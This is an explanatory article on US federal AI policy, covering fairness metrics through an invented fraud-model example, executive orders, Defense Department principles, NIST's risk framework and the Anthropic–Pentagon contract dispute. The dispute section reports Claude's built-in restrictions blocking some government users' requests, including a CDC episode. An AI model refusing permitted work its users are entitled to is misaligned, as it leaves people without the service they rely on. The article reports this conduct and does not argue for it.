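# US federal AI ethics, responsible AI frameworks and algorithmic fairness

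## How the federal government makes rules for AI

US federal policy on responsible AI consists of the principles, frameworks, orders and contract terms that govern how federal agencies build, buy and use artificial intelligence (AI). Much of it concerns fairness: whether an automated system treats some groups of people worse than others, and what an agency must do if it does. The first Trump administration, the Biden administration and the second Trump administration all wrote such rules, mostly through presidential orders and instructions to agencies. Few of the rules are statutes, so a good part of the policy changed direction when the presidency changed hands in January 2025.

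President Biden's main order on AI, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and President Trump's replacement for it, in the Federal Register (2025), use the same statutory definition of AI. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set, including chatbots and statistical models that sort paperwork. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order that makes "Super Intelligence", or "SI", the government's preferred term in official documents, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Earlier orders and memos use "AI".

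### A fraud model and its errors

Suppose an agency pays benefits and wants to catch fraudulent claims, but has too few investigators to read every file. It builds a model, which is software that takes in facts about a claim and produces a score from 0 to 100. Developers fit the model to training data, here several years of past claims that investigators marked as fraudulent or honest. A higher score means the claim looks more like the past frauds. The agency picks a threshold, say 70. Claims that score 70 or more go to an investigator, and payment stops in the meantime, while the agency pays the rest.

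Such a model makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is an honest claim that the model flags, which delays money the agency owes the claimant. A false negative is a fraudulent claim that the model misses and the agency pays. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. At 80, the agency would delay fewer honest claims and pay more fraudulent ones.

To find out whether the mistakes fall evenly, analysts count them separately for each protected group, meaning people who share a trait, such as race or sex, on which a law forbids discrimination. Invented counts for two groups might look like this:

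| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 50 | 100 |
| Fraudulent and flagged | 40 | 80 |
| Fraudulent and missed (false negatives) | 10 | 20 |
| Honest claims | 950 | 900 |
| Honest and flagged (false positives) | 95 | 180 |
| Honest and paid | 855 | 720 |
| Base rate | 5% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |

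The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome the model is meant to predict, in this case fraud. The false positive rate is the share of honest claims that the model flags (95 of 950 in group A). The false negative rate is the share of fraudulent claims that it misses (10 of 50).

An honest claimant in group B is twice as likely to have a payment frozen as an honest claimant in group A. An official could easily miss this difference by dividing the number of honest claimants flagged by all flagged claimants, instead of by all honest claimants. That share is almost the same in both groups, about 70% in group A and 69% in group B. A real agency also could not fill in the whole table, because it never learns of fraud that nobody investigated.

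### The offices involved

Several offices influence whether the agency must draw up such a table, publish it or act on it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, prepares the president's budget and oversees the agencies. Riccard, Brass and Schwemle (2023), in *Office of Management and Budget (OMB)*, describe a tension between the duties Congress gives it by statute and its role as the president's agent. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and guidelines. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress. The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges purchases that many agencies share, including AI services.

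Each agency has a chief AI officer. Under the OMB memo now in force, M-25-21 of April 2025, this officer promotes the use of AI, oversees compliance with the rules on risk and maintains the inventory of AI uses that most agencies must publish each year. The agency head may give the role to an existing official with significant expertise in AI, such as the chief information officer. The same person can therefore be responsible for expanding the agency's use of an AI system, such as a fraud model, and for checking that system.

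### The instruments, from strongest to weakest

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Every agency, company or person it covers | A later statute, or a court that finds it unconstitutional |
| Regulation | An agency, using power that Congress gave it | Everyone within its scope, public or private | A new rulemaking, a court, or Congress |
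| Executive order | The president | Mainly executive agencies and their officials | A later order, a court, or in many cases Congress |
| OMB memo | The director of OMB | Federal agencies | A later memo |
| Contract clause | An agency and a vendor, by agreement | Those two parties | Amendment, expiry or termination |
| Voluntary framework | Often NIST or GAO | Nobody, unless a law, memo or contract requires it | Its publisher revises or withdraws it |

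The two most important statutes for the government's own use of AI are the AI in Government Act of 2020, which required OMB to issue a memo on how agencies use AI, and the Advancing American AI Act, which provides for yearly inventories of that use. Older statutes that don't refer to AI, such as the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, also apply when software makes or influences a decision they cover.

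Regulations take longer to make than the instruments below them. An agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites public comments, typically for at least 30 days. It then publishes a final rule with its reasons and its responses to the comments, and the rule usually takes effect at least 30 days later. A court can strike the rule down if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its authority or skipped a step, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). An agency must generally follow the same procedure to repeal a rule, as the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* explains, so a new administration cannot drop one quickly. Exceptions to the procedure include guidance documents and rules on agency management, benefits and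 contracts. Most federal AI policy falls under one of these exceptions, which helps explain why presidents could write and rewrite it without taking public comment.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. Richards (2021) writes in *Executive Orders* that an order has the force of law only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. It stays in effect after the president who signed it leaves office, but the next president can normally revoke it at once and for any reason. Richards gives the example of a 1992 order in which George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post a notice telling employees that they did not have to join a union. Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush brought it back in 2001 and Obama revoked it again in 2009. Congress seldom settles these disputes, because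 a president who likes an order can veto a bill to cancel it. By one count that Richards cites, Congress has modified fewer than 4% of executive orders.

Biden's AI order also shows the limits of an executive order. Its definition of "agency" excludes the independent regulatory agencies, which Congress partly insulated from White House control. So Biden directed the secretary of housing to issue guidance on tenant screening, but only "encouraged" the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to do the same.

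OMB memos usually carry out a presidential order, but they can also rest on a statute. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025) relies on the 2020 act and uses its definition of an agency. The memo therefore covers independent regulatory agencies that the presidential orders left out, even though it ranks below those orders. It governs only agencies' own use of AI, creates no rights for the public and does not apply to national security systems. It would not cover a state agency running the same fraud model.

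Agencies turn M-25-21 into internal directives, which can be less strict than the memo. The Department of Homeland Security revised its AI directive in September 2026 and let its chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, including the list of prohibited uses, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told her that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so on paper the memo's minimum requirements still apply. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, expects that a capable officer could argue around that condition.

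A memo can't bind a company directly, but a company that chooses to sell to the government must follow the terms of its contract. If the agency buys its fraud model instead of building it, the contract determines whether the vendor has to hand over test results for each group. Vought recommends clauses that support continued monitoring of a purchased system's performance and that stop vendors from training commercial products on government data without permission.

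The government can make parts of a voluntary framework mandatory by writing them into a binding policy. In 2023, Biden directed OMB to set minimum practices for agencies based on two voluntary documents, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

### The main orders

| Date | Order | What the president did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2020 | 13960 | Trump set principles for civilian agencies' use of AI |
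| 30 October 2023 | 14110 | Biden gave agencies a long list of tasks on AI safety, civil rights and government use |
| 20 January 2025 | 14148 | Trump revoked Order 14110 |
| 23 January 2025 | 14179 | Trump set a new AI policy and ordered a review of everything done under 14110 |
| 23 April 2025 | 14281 | Trump turned agencies away from disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral rule can discriminate |
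| 23 July 2025 | 14319 | Trump set "Unbiased AI Principles" for language models that the government buys |

Later orders deal more with the industry than with agencies' own systems. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), targets state AI laws. According to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026), Trump asked developers in June 2026 to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release.

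In Executive Order 14110, Biden made "advancing equity and civil rights" one of eight principles and attached tasks and deadlines to it. The attorney general had 90 days to convene the heads of the federal civil rights offices, and a year to report on AI in sentencing, parole, bail, policing and prisons. The labor secretary had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on AI in hiring. Agencies were to use their civil rights offices to fight unlawful discrimination caused by AI in federal benefit programs.

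Biden gave more detailed instructions for benefit systems like the fraud model. He gave the secretary of health and human services 180 days to publish a plan for the automated systems that states and localities use to run the department's programs. The plan was to promote notice to recipients, regular checks for unjust denials, appeals to a human reviewer and analysis of whether the systems produced equitable outcomes. He also directed the agriculture secretary to issue similar guidance for that department's benefit programs.

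Biden also gave OMB 150 days to set minimum practices for any federal AI that affects people's rights or safety. The practices he listed included "assessing and mitigating disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination". On the 150th day, OMB issued memo M-24-10, Young (2024), *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which also required every agency to appoint a chief AI officer.

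Trump revoked Order 14110 on the first day of his second term. It was one of 78 actions listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), along with Biden's two general orders on racial equity. The two-page Order 14179, which people often credit with the revocation, came three days later. In it Trump set a national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for an action plan within 180 days. He told officials to identify all actions taken under Order 14110 that conflicted with this policy, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind them where the law allowed. Order 14179 has no provision on civil rights. The word "bias" occurs in it once, where Trump calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In Order 14110 the word had mostly appeared in connection with discrimination,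 as when Biden encouraged housing and consumer finance regulators to have lenders check their models for "bias or disparities affecting protected groups".

M-24-10 stayed in effect for ten weeks after the executive order behind it was revoked. Trump had given OMB 60 days to revise the memo, and Vought replaced it on 3 April 2025, ten days late. The new memo still directs agencies to protect civil rights and to mitigate "any unlawful discrimination". Vought cites the AI in Government Act for that instruction, and a president cannot revoke a statute.

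## Ethical principles in civilian and military agencies

An ethical principle names a value that an organisation should respect, such as fairness or accountability, whereas a rule specifies an act, so an outsider can check whether someone has committed it. Suppose the benefits agency adopts the principle that its fraud model will treat all claimants fairly. The model freezes payments to 20% of honest claimants in group B but only 10% in group A, so a claimant in group B has grounds to complain. An official could answer that the model treats the groups equally because it misses 20% of the frauds in both. The principle does not settle who is right, but the claimant would win under a rule that no group's false positive rate may be more than 1.5 times another's.

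Principles are still useful because officials can often agree on them even when they would never agree on a numerical standard, and because they also cover systems that nobody has built yet. Federal bodies published four lists of AI principles between February 2020 and October 2022.

| List | Principles | Scope | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, February 2020 | Responsible; equitable; traceable; reliable; governable | The department's AI, in combat and elsewhere | Not revoked, but the secretary has rejected "equitable AI" |
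| Intelligence community, July 2020 | Lawfulness and integrity; transparency and accountability; objectivity and equity; a focus on people in building and using AI; security and resilience; reliance on science and technology | Intelligence agencies | Still on the community's public website |
| Executive Order 13960, December 2020 | Respect for law and national values; a clear purpose, with benefits that outweigh the risks; accuracy; safety and security; results that people can understand; defined human roles and good records; regular testing; openness with Congress and the public; accountability for safeguards | Agencies' AI outside defense and national security systems | In force |
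| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, October 2022 | Safe and effective systems; algorithmic discrimination protections; data privacy; notice and explanation; human alternatives, consideration and fallback | Automated systems, public or private, that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to vital services | Never binding; offline since January 2025 except in archives |

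### Fairness in the four lists

The lists overlap a good deal on reliability, accountability and obedience to the law. They differ most on fairness.

The Defense Department has committed to taking "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities", which is weaker than what its advisers wanted. In 2018 the department asked the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outsiders from business and universities, to propose principles. The board's text, which appears in ANSI's *Defense Innovation Board Report on AI Features Ethics Principles Recommendations* (2019), would have had the department avoid unintended bias "that would inadvertently cause harm to persons". Minimizing is a weaker duty because a developer can reduce a bias as far as is practical without avoiding it. Dropping the phrase about harm widened the duty on paper to cover biases that hurt nobody, and it removed the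 only indication of which biases matter most.

The word "unintended" is there because armed forces want some biases. The Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document* explains that the board chose "equitable" over "fair" because the military seeks an unfair advantage over its adversaries. A targeting system, for instance, should be far more likely to pick out enemy fighters than civilians.

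In its *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, treats bias largely as a threat to good analysis. The agencies commit to identifying and mitigating bias as part of their duty to provide objective intelligence. A translation model that made messages in one dialect sound more menacing than they are would be biased in this sense, even if no one suffered discrimination. Under a separate principle, the agencies promise to comply with laws and policies that protect civil rights.

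None of the nine principles in President Trump's Executive Order 13960 refers to bias or fairness. The closest one requires agencies to use AI consistently with the Constitution and other laws, including civil rights laws. The order therefore requires agencies to be fair only to the extent that discrimination law does.

The Blueprint has by far the most detail. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which wrote it under Biden, defined algorithmic discrimination as unjustified different treatment or impacts that disfavor people because of race, sex, age, disability or another legally protected trait. It asked developers to test for disparities before and after deployment, to watch for data that stands in for a protected trait, and to publish the results where possible. A benefits agency that followed this advice would have to produce something like the table of errors for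 groups A and B. The Blueprint came closest of the lists to a set of rules on fairness, but it was the one with no legal force. The office stated that it was not binding and was not government policy.

### The lists today

Biden left Order 13960 in place, and Trump has not revoked it. Its most lasting part is the requirement that agencies publish an inventory of their AI uses, which Congress later wrote into the Advancing American AI Act. The Blueprint, which needed no revocation, disappeared with the rest of Biden's White House website when Trump took office, but the National Archives keeps a copy.

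ODNI still posts its principles, but they have never had much independent force. MeriTalk's *ODNI Released AI Principles Framework for IC* notes that the office describes them as general norms that do not modify any law, executive order or policy. OMB's M-25-21 does not reinforce them, because it exempts intelligence agencies from its minimum practices.

The Defense Department's announcement of its AI ethics principles, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, now carries a notice that it belongs to a historical collection. The notice is a general warning that old web pages may be out of date, and it does not withdraw the principles.

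### A hard case: the drone-video model

Suppose the Air Force wants software that scans drone video and flags people who appear to be carrying weapons, with an analyst reviewing each flag. Suppose also that in testing, the model wrongly flags 2% of unarmed people in trousers and jackets but 6% of those in long robes, because robes hide the outline of the body and the training footage contained few of them. In a region where most people wear robes, unarmed farmers in robes would be flagged three times as often as unarmed office workers in trousers and jackets. What would the Defense Department have to do, or fail to do, to violate its duty to take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias?

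The department would plainly breach the principle if nobody checked the model's errors by type of clothing or by anything else, because it would have taken no deliberate steps. Almost any effort would avoid such a plain breach. For example, if the developer added a few hundred clips of people in robes and the error rate fell from 6% to 5%, that would be a deliberate step that reduced the bias.

Whether the department minimized the bias depends on what it is willing to give up. Engineers might cut the false flags among people in robes to 3% by raising the model's threshold, but the model would then miss 25% of armed people instead of 10%. Those misses would endanger American soldiers, and the principle doesn't specify how to weigh their safety against the safety of farmers.

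The text also supports two readings of "unintended". On the first, a bias becomes intended if the commander fields the model after test results have shown the gap. The principle would then stop applying once someone had found the problem. On the second, more sensible reading, a bias is unintended when it serves no military purpose, regardless of who knows about it.

"Bias" is also hard to define. US discrimination law doesn't treat clothing as a protected trait, and foreign civilians generally can't invoke that law anyway. An official could truthfully say that the model treats all protected groups alike.

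A strike on a target that a model wrongly flagged might break the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify their targets. That obligation applies regardless of the ethical principle. The principle could add a duty on the people who build and buy the model, before it is used, but only if someone turns it into a requirement specific enough for a developer to fail.

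### From the 2022 pathway to the 2026 strategy

The Department of Defense spent several years trying to put its AI ethical principles into practice. In June 2022 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, signed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, which assigned tasks under six headings, from governance and acquisition to workforce training. One task was to write standard contract language that would let the government independently test a vendor's system and obtain a remedy if the system could not be used in line with the principles. In January 2023 the department also revised its directive on autonomous weapons to require that AI in such weapons be consistent with the principles. This gave the principles some force, because a directive binds the department's staff.

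The Responsible AI Toolkit followed in November 2023. The website guides a project team through a sequence of assessments, with tools for each, and draws partly on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The team working on the drone-video model would first list its concerns, such as a higher error rate for people in robes. It would then set a measurable limit for each, for example that the model may wrongly flag no more than 3% of unarmed people in any type of clothing. The team would later test the model against that limit, record the result and keep monitoring the model in use.

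The toolkit supplies much of what the principle lacks, because a developer can fail to meet a 3% limit. However, using the toolkit is voluntary, and the team sets the limit itself and could have chosen 6%.

Pete Hegseth took a different approach in his January 2026 strategy, Department of War (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which uses the name Trump gave the Defense Department in September 2025. Under the heading "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", Hegseth does not mention the five principles. He bars models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and calls for models without usage policies "that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the department's chief AI office 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity, and purchasing guidance followed in October 2026. He gave another official 180 days to add "any lawful use" language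 to every contract for AI services. He also told the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy.

He was blunter in a speech that Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) dates to 12 January. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying, "Gone are the days of equitable AI". He redefined responsible AI as truthful AI that the department uses securely and within the law. Although he did not revoke the department's principle on bias, that principle is called "Equitable", so it's hard to read his remark as anything but a repudiation.

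The official idea of bias has also changed. The drone-video model makes more mistakes about people in robes because its training data included too few of them, not because anyone tuned it for ideological reasons. A benchmark that checks a chatbot for political slant would not detect this problem. A program manager who cares about accuracy could still test for it, and nothing in the strategy forbids doing so.

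Hegseth challenges the other four principles less directly. He does not tell staff to give up responsibility for AI, stop documenting it or remove the off switch. But testing is central to the principle of reliability, and he lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". He also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The ethical principles, the toolkit and the weapons directive are all department policy, so the board could presumably waive what they require, leaving statutes, the Constitution and the law of armed conflict as the firm limits.

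### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at the Oxford Internet Institute, had predicted this sort of weakness in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). By then, at least 84 public and private initiatives had issued statements of AI ethics, and many had converged on values close to the classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. Mittelstadt accepted that principles have helped in medicine, but argued that they work there because of four supports that AI development lacks.

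- **Common aims and fiduciary duties.** Doctors and patients both want the patient to get well, and the law in many places obliges doctors to put the patient's interests first. A company that builds a fraud model owes its duties to its shareholders and to the agency that pays it. It has no comparable duty to the claimants.
- **Professional history and norms.** Medicine has had centuries to work out what makes a good doctor, often in response to scandals. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no shared tradition of this kind.
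- **Methods for putting principles into practice.** Hospitals have ethics committees, review boards and a stock of past cases. AI teams have to work out for themselves what fairness requires of a particular model, and reasonable teams will reach incompatible answers.
- **Legal and professional accountability.** A doctor can lose a licence or face a malpractice suit. A developer who ignores a code of ethics can usually go on working.

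Mittelstadt claimed only that principles "alone" are not enough. He called for licensing developers who work on high-risk systems, focusing more on organisations than on individual engineers, and treating ethics as a continuing process. Most of his critics accept his claim but disagree with him about what principles are for and how easily the missing supports can be built.

In *From What to How* (2020), Jessica Morley, Luciano Floridi and colleagues catalogued existing tools for applying ethical principles at each stage of building a system. Their findings only partly support Mittelstadt's criticism that methods are lacking. They found plenty of tools, but many dealt with explaining a finished model and few were easy for developers to use.

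In *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022), Elizabeth Seger concedes that high-level principles are a poor starting point for design rules. She argues that they are valuable mainly because they influence a field's culture. People who keep hearing that their work has ethical consequences come to expect themselves and their colleagues to consider those consequences. This is plausible but hard to test, and a culture that depends on leaders repeating certain principles is vulnerable to a change of leader.

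Mittelstadt was also writing chiefly about private companies. Military officers belong to an old profession with its own norms, swear an oath, and can face a court-martial. The Defense Department had also built some methods for applying its principles by 2023. On three of the four contrasts, it looked more like medicine than a software company does. But no person or body outside the department could hold the secretary to the principle on bias, and this gap mattered when Hegseth disowned that principle.

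The Blueprint is the best federal evidence that principles can become rules if someone with authority chooses to convert them. Some of its recommendations, such as testing before use and appeal to a human, became part of OMB's minimum practices and remain in M-25-21.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

A vendor can also set ethical limits by contract, as Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, did when it sold to the military. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US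 District Court for the Northern District of California treats these facts as undisputed.

Anthropic's limits are more like rules than the department's principles are. The department's principle on responsibility calls for "appropriate" judgment and care, whereas Anthropic named two uses that would break the contract. But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those terms and could not see how the department used Claude.

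In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the department began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for giving its staff access to AI models. The department wanted Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also objected to relying on existing law to limit surveillance, because legislators wrote it before AI could piece together so much information about people. He argued that a lawful program might still collect more about Americans than its users intended.

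Hegseth argued for the department that the president and the officials he appoints decide how the military fights, within the law, and that no supplier may hold a veto. He told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who led the talks, raised a practical concern, testifying that Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that sides with the department, stresses this point. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) writes that a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses creates operational uncertainty.

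Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, which is a strong argument for the department. But the department could have avoided any veto by buying from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it did not, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat implies that Claude is a danger to the military, although the second implies that it is indispensable. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, and the government took four measures.

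| Measure | What the government ordered | Ruling so far |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive, 27 February | All federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's technology, some within six months | Unlawful (district court, August) |
| Hegseth's directive, 27 February | Military contractors may not do any business with Anthropic | Unlawful (district court, August) |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, 3 March | The department excludes Anthropic from purchases for national security systems | Unlawful (district court, August) |
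| Exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | The department and its contractors may not use Claude in the department's information systems | Lawful (D.C. Circuit, September) |

Trump announced his directive on social media, where he described Anthropic as a "radical left, woke company". Within hours, the General Services Administration suspended Claude on its AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to it. Other agencies followed over the next few days.

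Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because different courts review the two supply chain statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the first three measures that month and ruled on them on 27 August, mostly in Anthropic's favor. She held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which violates the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand, which violates the Fifth. Section 3252 deals with the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit that description, and that Hegseth had no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

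She also found the security rationale hard to believe. The government's reasons were set out in a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The evidence showed that the company cannot access a model once the department has installed it, so the government argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. The department and its cloud providers test every new version before use, and the government did not explain why those tests would be inadequate. On 4 March, one day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

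Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also declined to rule against five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, on one of the statutory claims because there was too little evidence that they had made final decisions. She emphasized that the Pentagon may choose whatever AI vendor it likes. The government was likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

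The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on the 2018 act. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued, and on 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in the continued use of Claude (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). He noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once blocked requests from government users, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. He left it to the president and the secretary to decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

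The two rulings conflict partly because they apply different statutes. Under the 2018 act the risk can come from any person, while section 3252 requires an adversary. But the judges also read the same events differently. Lin discussed a 2025 episode in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency on a fix. She also found that Amodei had told the department he had no objection to the overseas operation. On free speech, Lin saw the department's action as retaliation for criticism, while Katsas saw it as a response to a supplier's refusal of a contract term the department considered essential.

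Katsas's view of the First Amendment claim is easier to defend for the exclusion than it would be for the other three measures. A buyer who needs a certain contract term can reasonably stop buying from a company that won't offer it. That reason does not justify forbidding a contractor from using Claude in its civilian business or making the Treasury drop it.

Together, the rulings let the department keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run for it. They do not let it ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic, and agencies may not cut the company off simply because Trump told them to. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was already close to moving its classified AI work to other models.

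On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argues that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's summary of the petition in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

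## Risk management frameworks from NIST and GAO

A risk management framework sets out a process rather than a list of principles. Staff identify what could go wrong with a system, measure those risks, decide what to do about them and keep checking. NIST wrote one for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and GAO wrote another that auditors can use to examine federal agencies.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The benefits agency's fraud model flags 10% of honest claimants in group A and 20% in group B. If a flag freezes a payment for 30 days, honest claimants face an average delay of 3 days in group A and 6 days in group B. Hiring more investigators might shorten each freeze to 10 days, which would reduce the average delays to 1 day and 2 days. Both groups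 would be harmed much less, but the average delay in group B would still be twice that in group A.

NIST leaves the agency to decide whether either result is acceptable. Under its framework, each organisation defines a reasonable "risk tolerance", the amount of risk it is ready to bear, unless a law, regulation or industry guideline already does. NIST had a good reason for this, since no single error limit could suit both a film recommender and a tumor detector. The drawback is that the agency sets the limit on a risk that the claimants bear.

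NIST comes closest to setting a limit itself when it advises organisations to stop developing and using a system that poses unacceptable risks, such as one already causing severe harm. The organisation still decides which harms are severe.

### The seven traits of trustworthy AI

Congress called for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST released it in January 2023 after spending 18 months on it and working with more than 240 organisations, according to the framework's website. The framework describes seven traits of a trustworthy AI system.

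| Trait | Meaning | What it could require of the fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does the job it is meant for, and keeps doing it | It picks out real fraud in this year's claims, as well as in the old ones it learned from |
| Safe | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | A freeze never leaves a claimant without money for medicine |
| Secure and resilient | It withstands attacks and unexpected events | Fraudsters cannot tamper with the training data |
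| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and its outputs | Claimants learn that software flagged them, and which official is responsible |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can find out how it works and what its output means | An investigator can see that a mismatch in reported income raised the score |
| Privacy-enhanced | It limits intrusion and the disclosure of personal information | It uses no more personal data than it needs |
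| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its makers and users address inequality, harmful bias and discrimination | The agency knows about the gap in false positives and deals with it |

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other traits, because a model that flagged claims at random would be useless however well it protected privacy. The traits can also conflict. If the agency deletes claimants' race from its records to protect their privacy, it can no longer count the model's errors by race. Analysts can measure such a tradeoff, but NIST accepts that the measurements don't determine which trait should take priority.

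NIST also separates fairness from the removal of bias. Suppose the agency equalised the model's error rates across all groups, but its online appeal form did not work with the screen readers that blind people use. Blind claimants would still have a worse chance of getting their money back.

### Three kinds of bias

The framework's account of bias comes from a longer NIST document, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Special Publication 1270, March 2022), by Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues. The document starts from the statistical definition of bias as an error that pushes results in one direction, unlike random errors, which cancel out on average. NIST considers this definition too narrow to cover all the risks that bias in AI creates, so it sorts bias into three kinds, any of which can arise without prejudice or intent to discriminate.

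Systemic bias comes from the way institutions and societies work. Suppose the benefits agency printed its claim forms only in English for many years. Honest claimants with poor English made more mistakes on them, and investigators recorded some of these mistakes as fraud. A model trained on those records will treat mistakes typical of non-native speakers as signs of fraud.

Statistical and computational bias comes from the data or the algorithm, often because the sample does not represent the people the model will be used on. If most of the agency's past claims came from city workers with steady monthly wages, the model may wrongly flag a seasonal farm worker's irregular income as concealment.

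Human bias concerns how people think, including how they use a system's output. An investigator who sees a score of 85 before opening a file may read an ambiguous bank statement as proof of guilt, although the same statement would have seemed innocent next to a score of 20.

Each kind of bias needs a different remedy. Training the model on more claims from farm workers would help with the statistical bias. Training it on more claims from English-only forms would make the systemic bias worse, because the model would learn more of the investigators' mistakes. Those mistakes might not appear at all in the table of errors for groups A and B, because if investigators wrongly recorded an honest claim as fraud, the analyst would count the model's flag on a similar claim as a success.

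In 2022, NIST recommended that developers look for bias beyond their data and software, in the wider social conditions that influence how people build technology. That advice is sound, but it gives engineers less to act on than a statistical test would, because they can rebalance a sample but usually can't change the forms used to collect the data.

### The fraud model in four functions

The framework's core consists of 72 desired outcomes, which NIST groups under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each outcome has a code, such as MEASURE 2.11. Organisations may choose among the outcomes and return to earlier ones as they learn more, and NIST does not intend them as a checklist. Most organisations would set up the govern function first and then turn to map.

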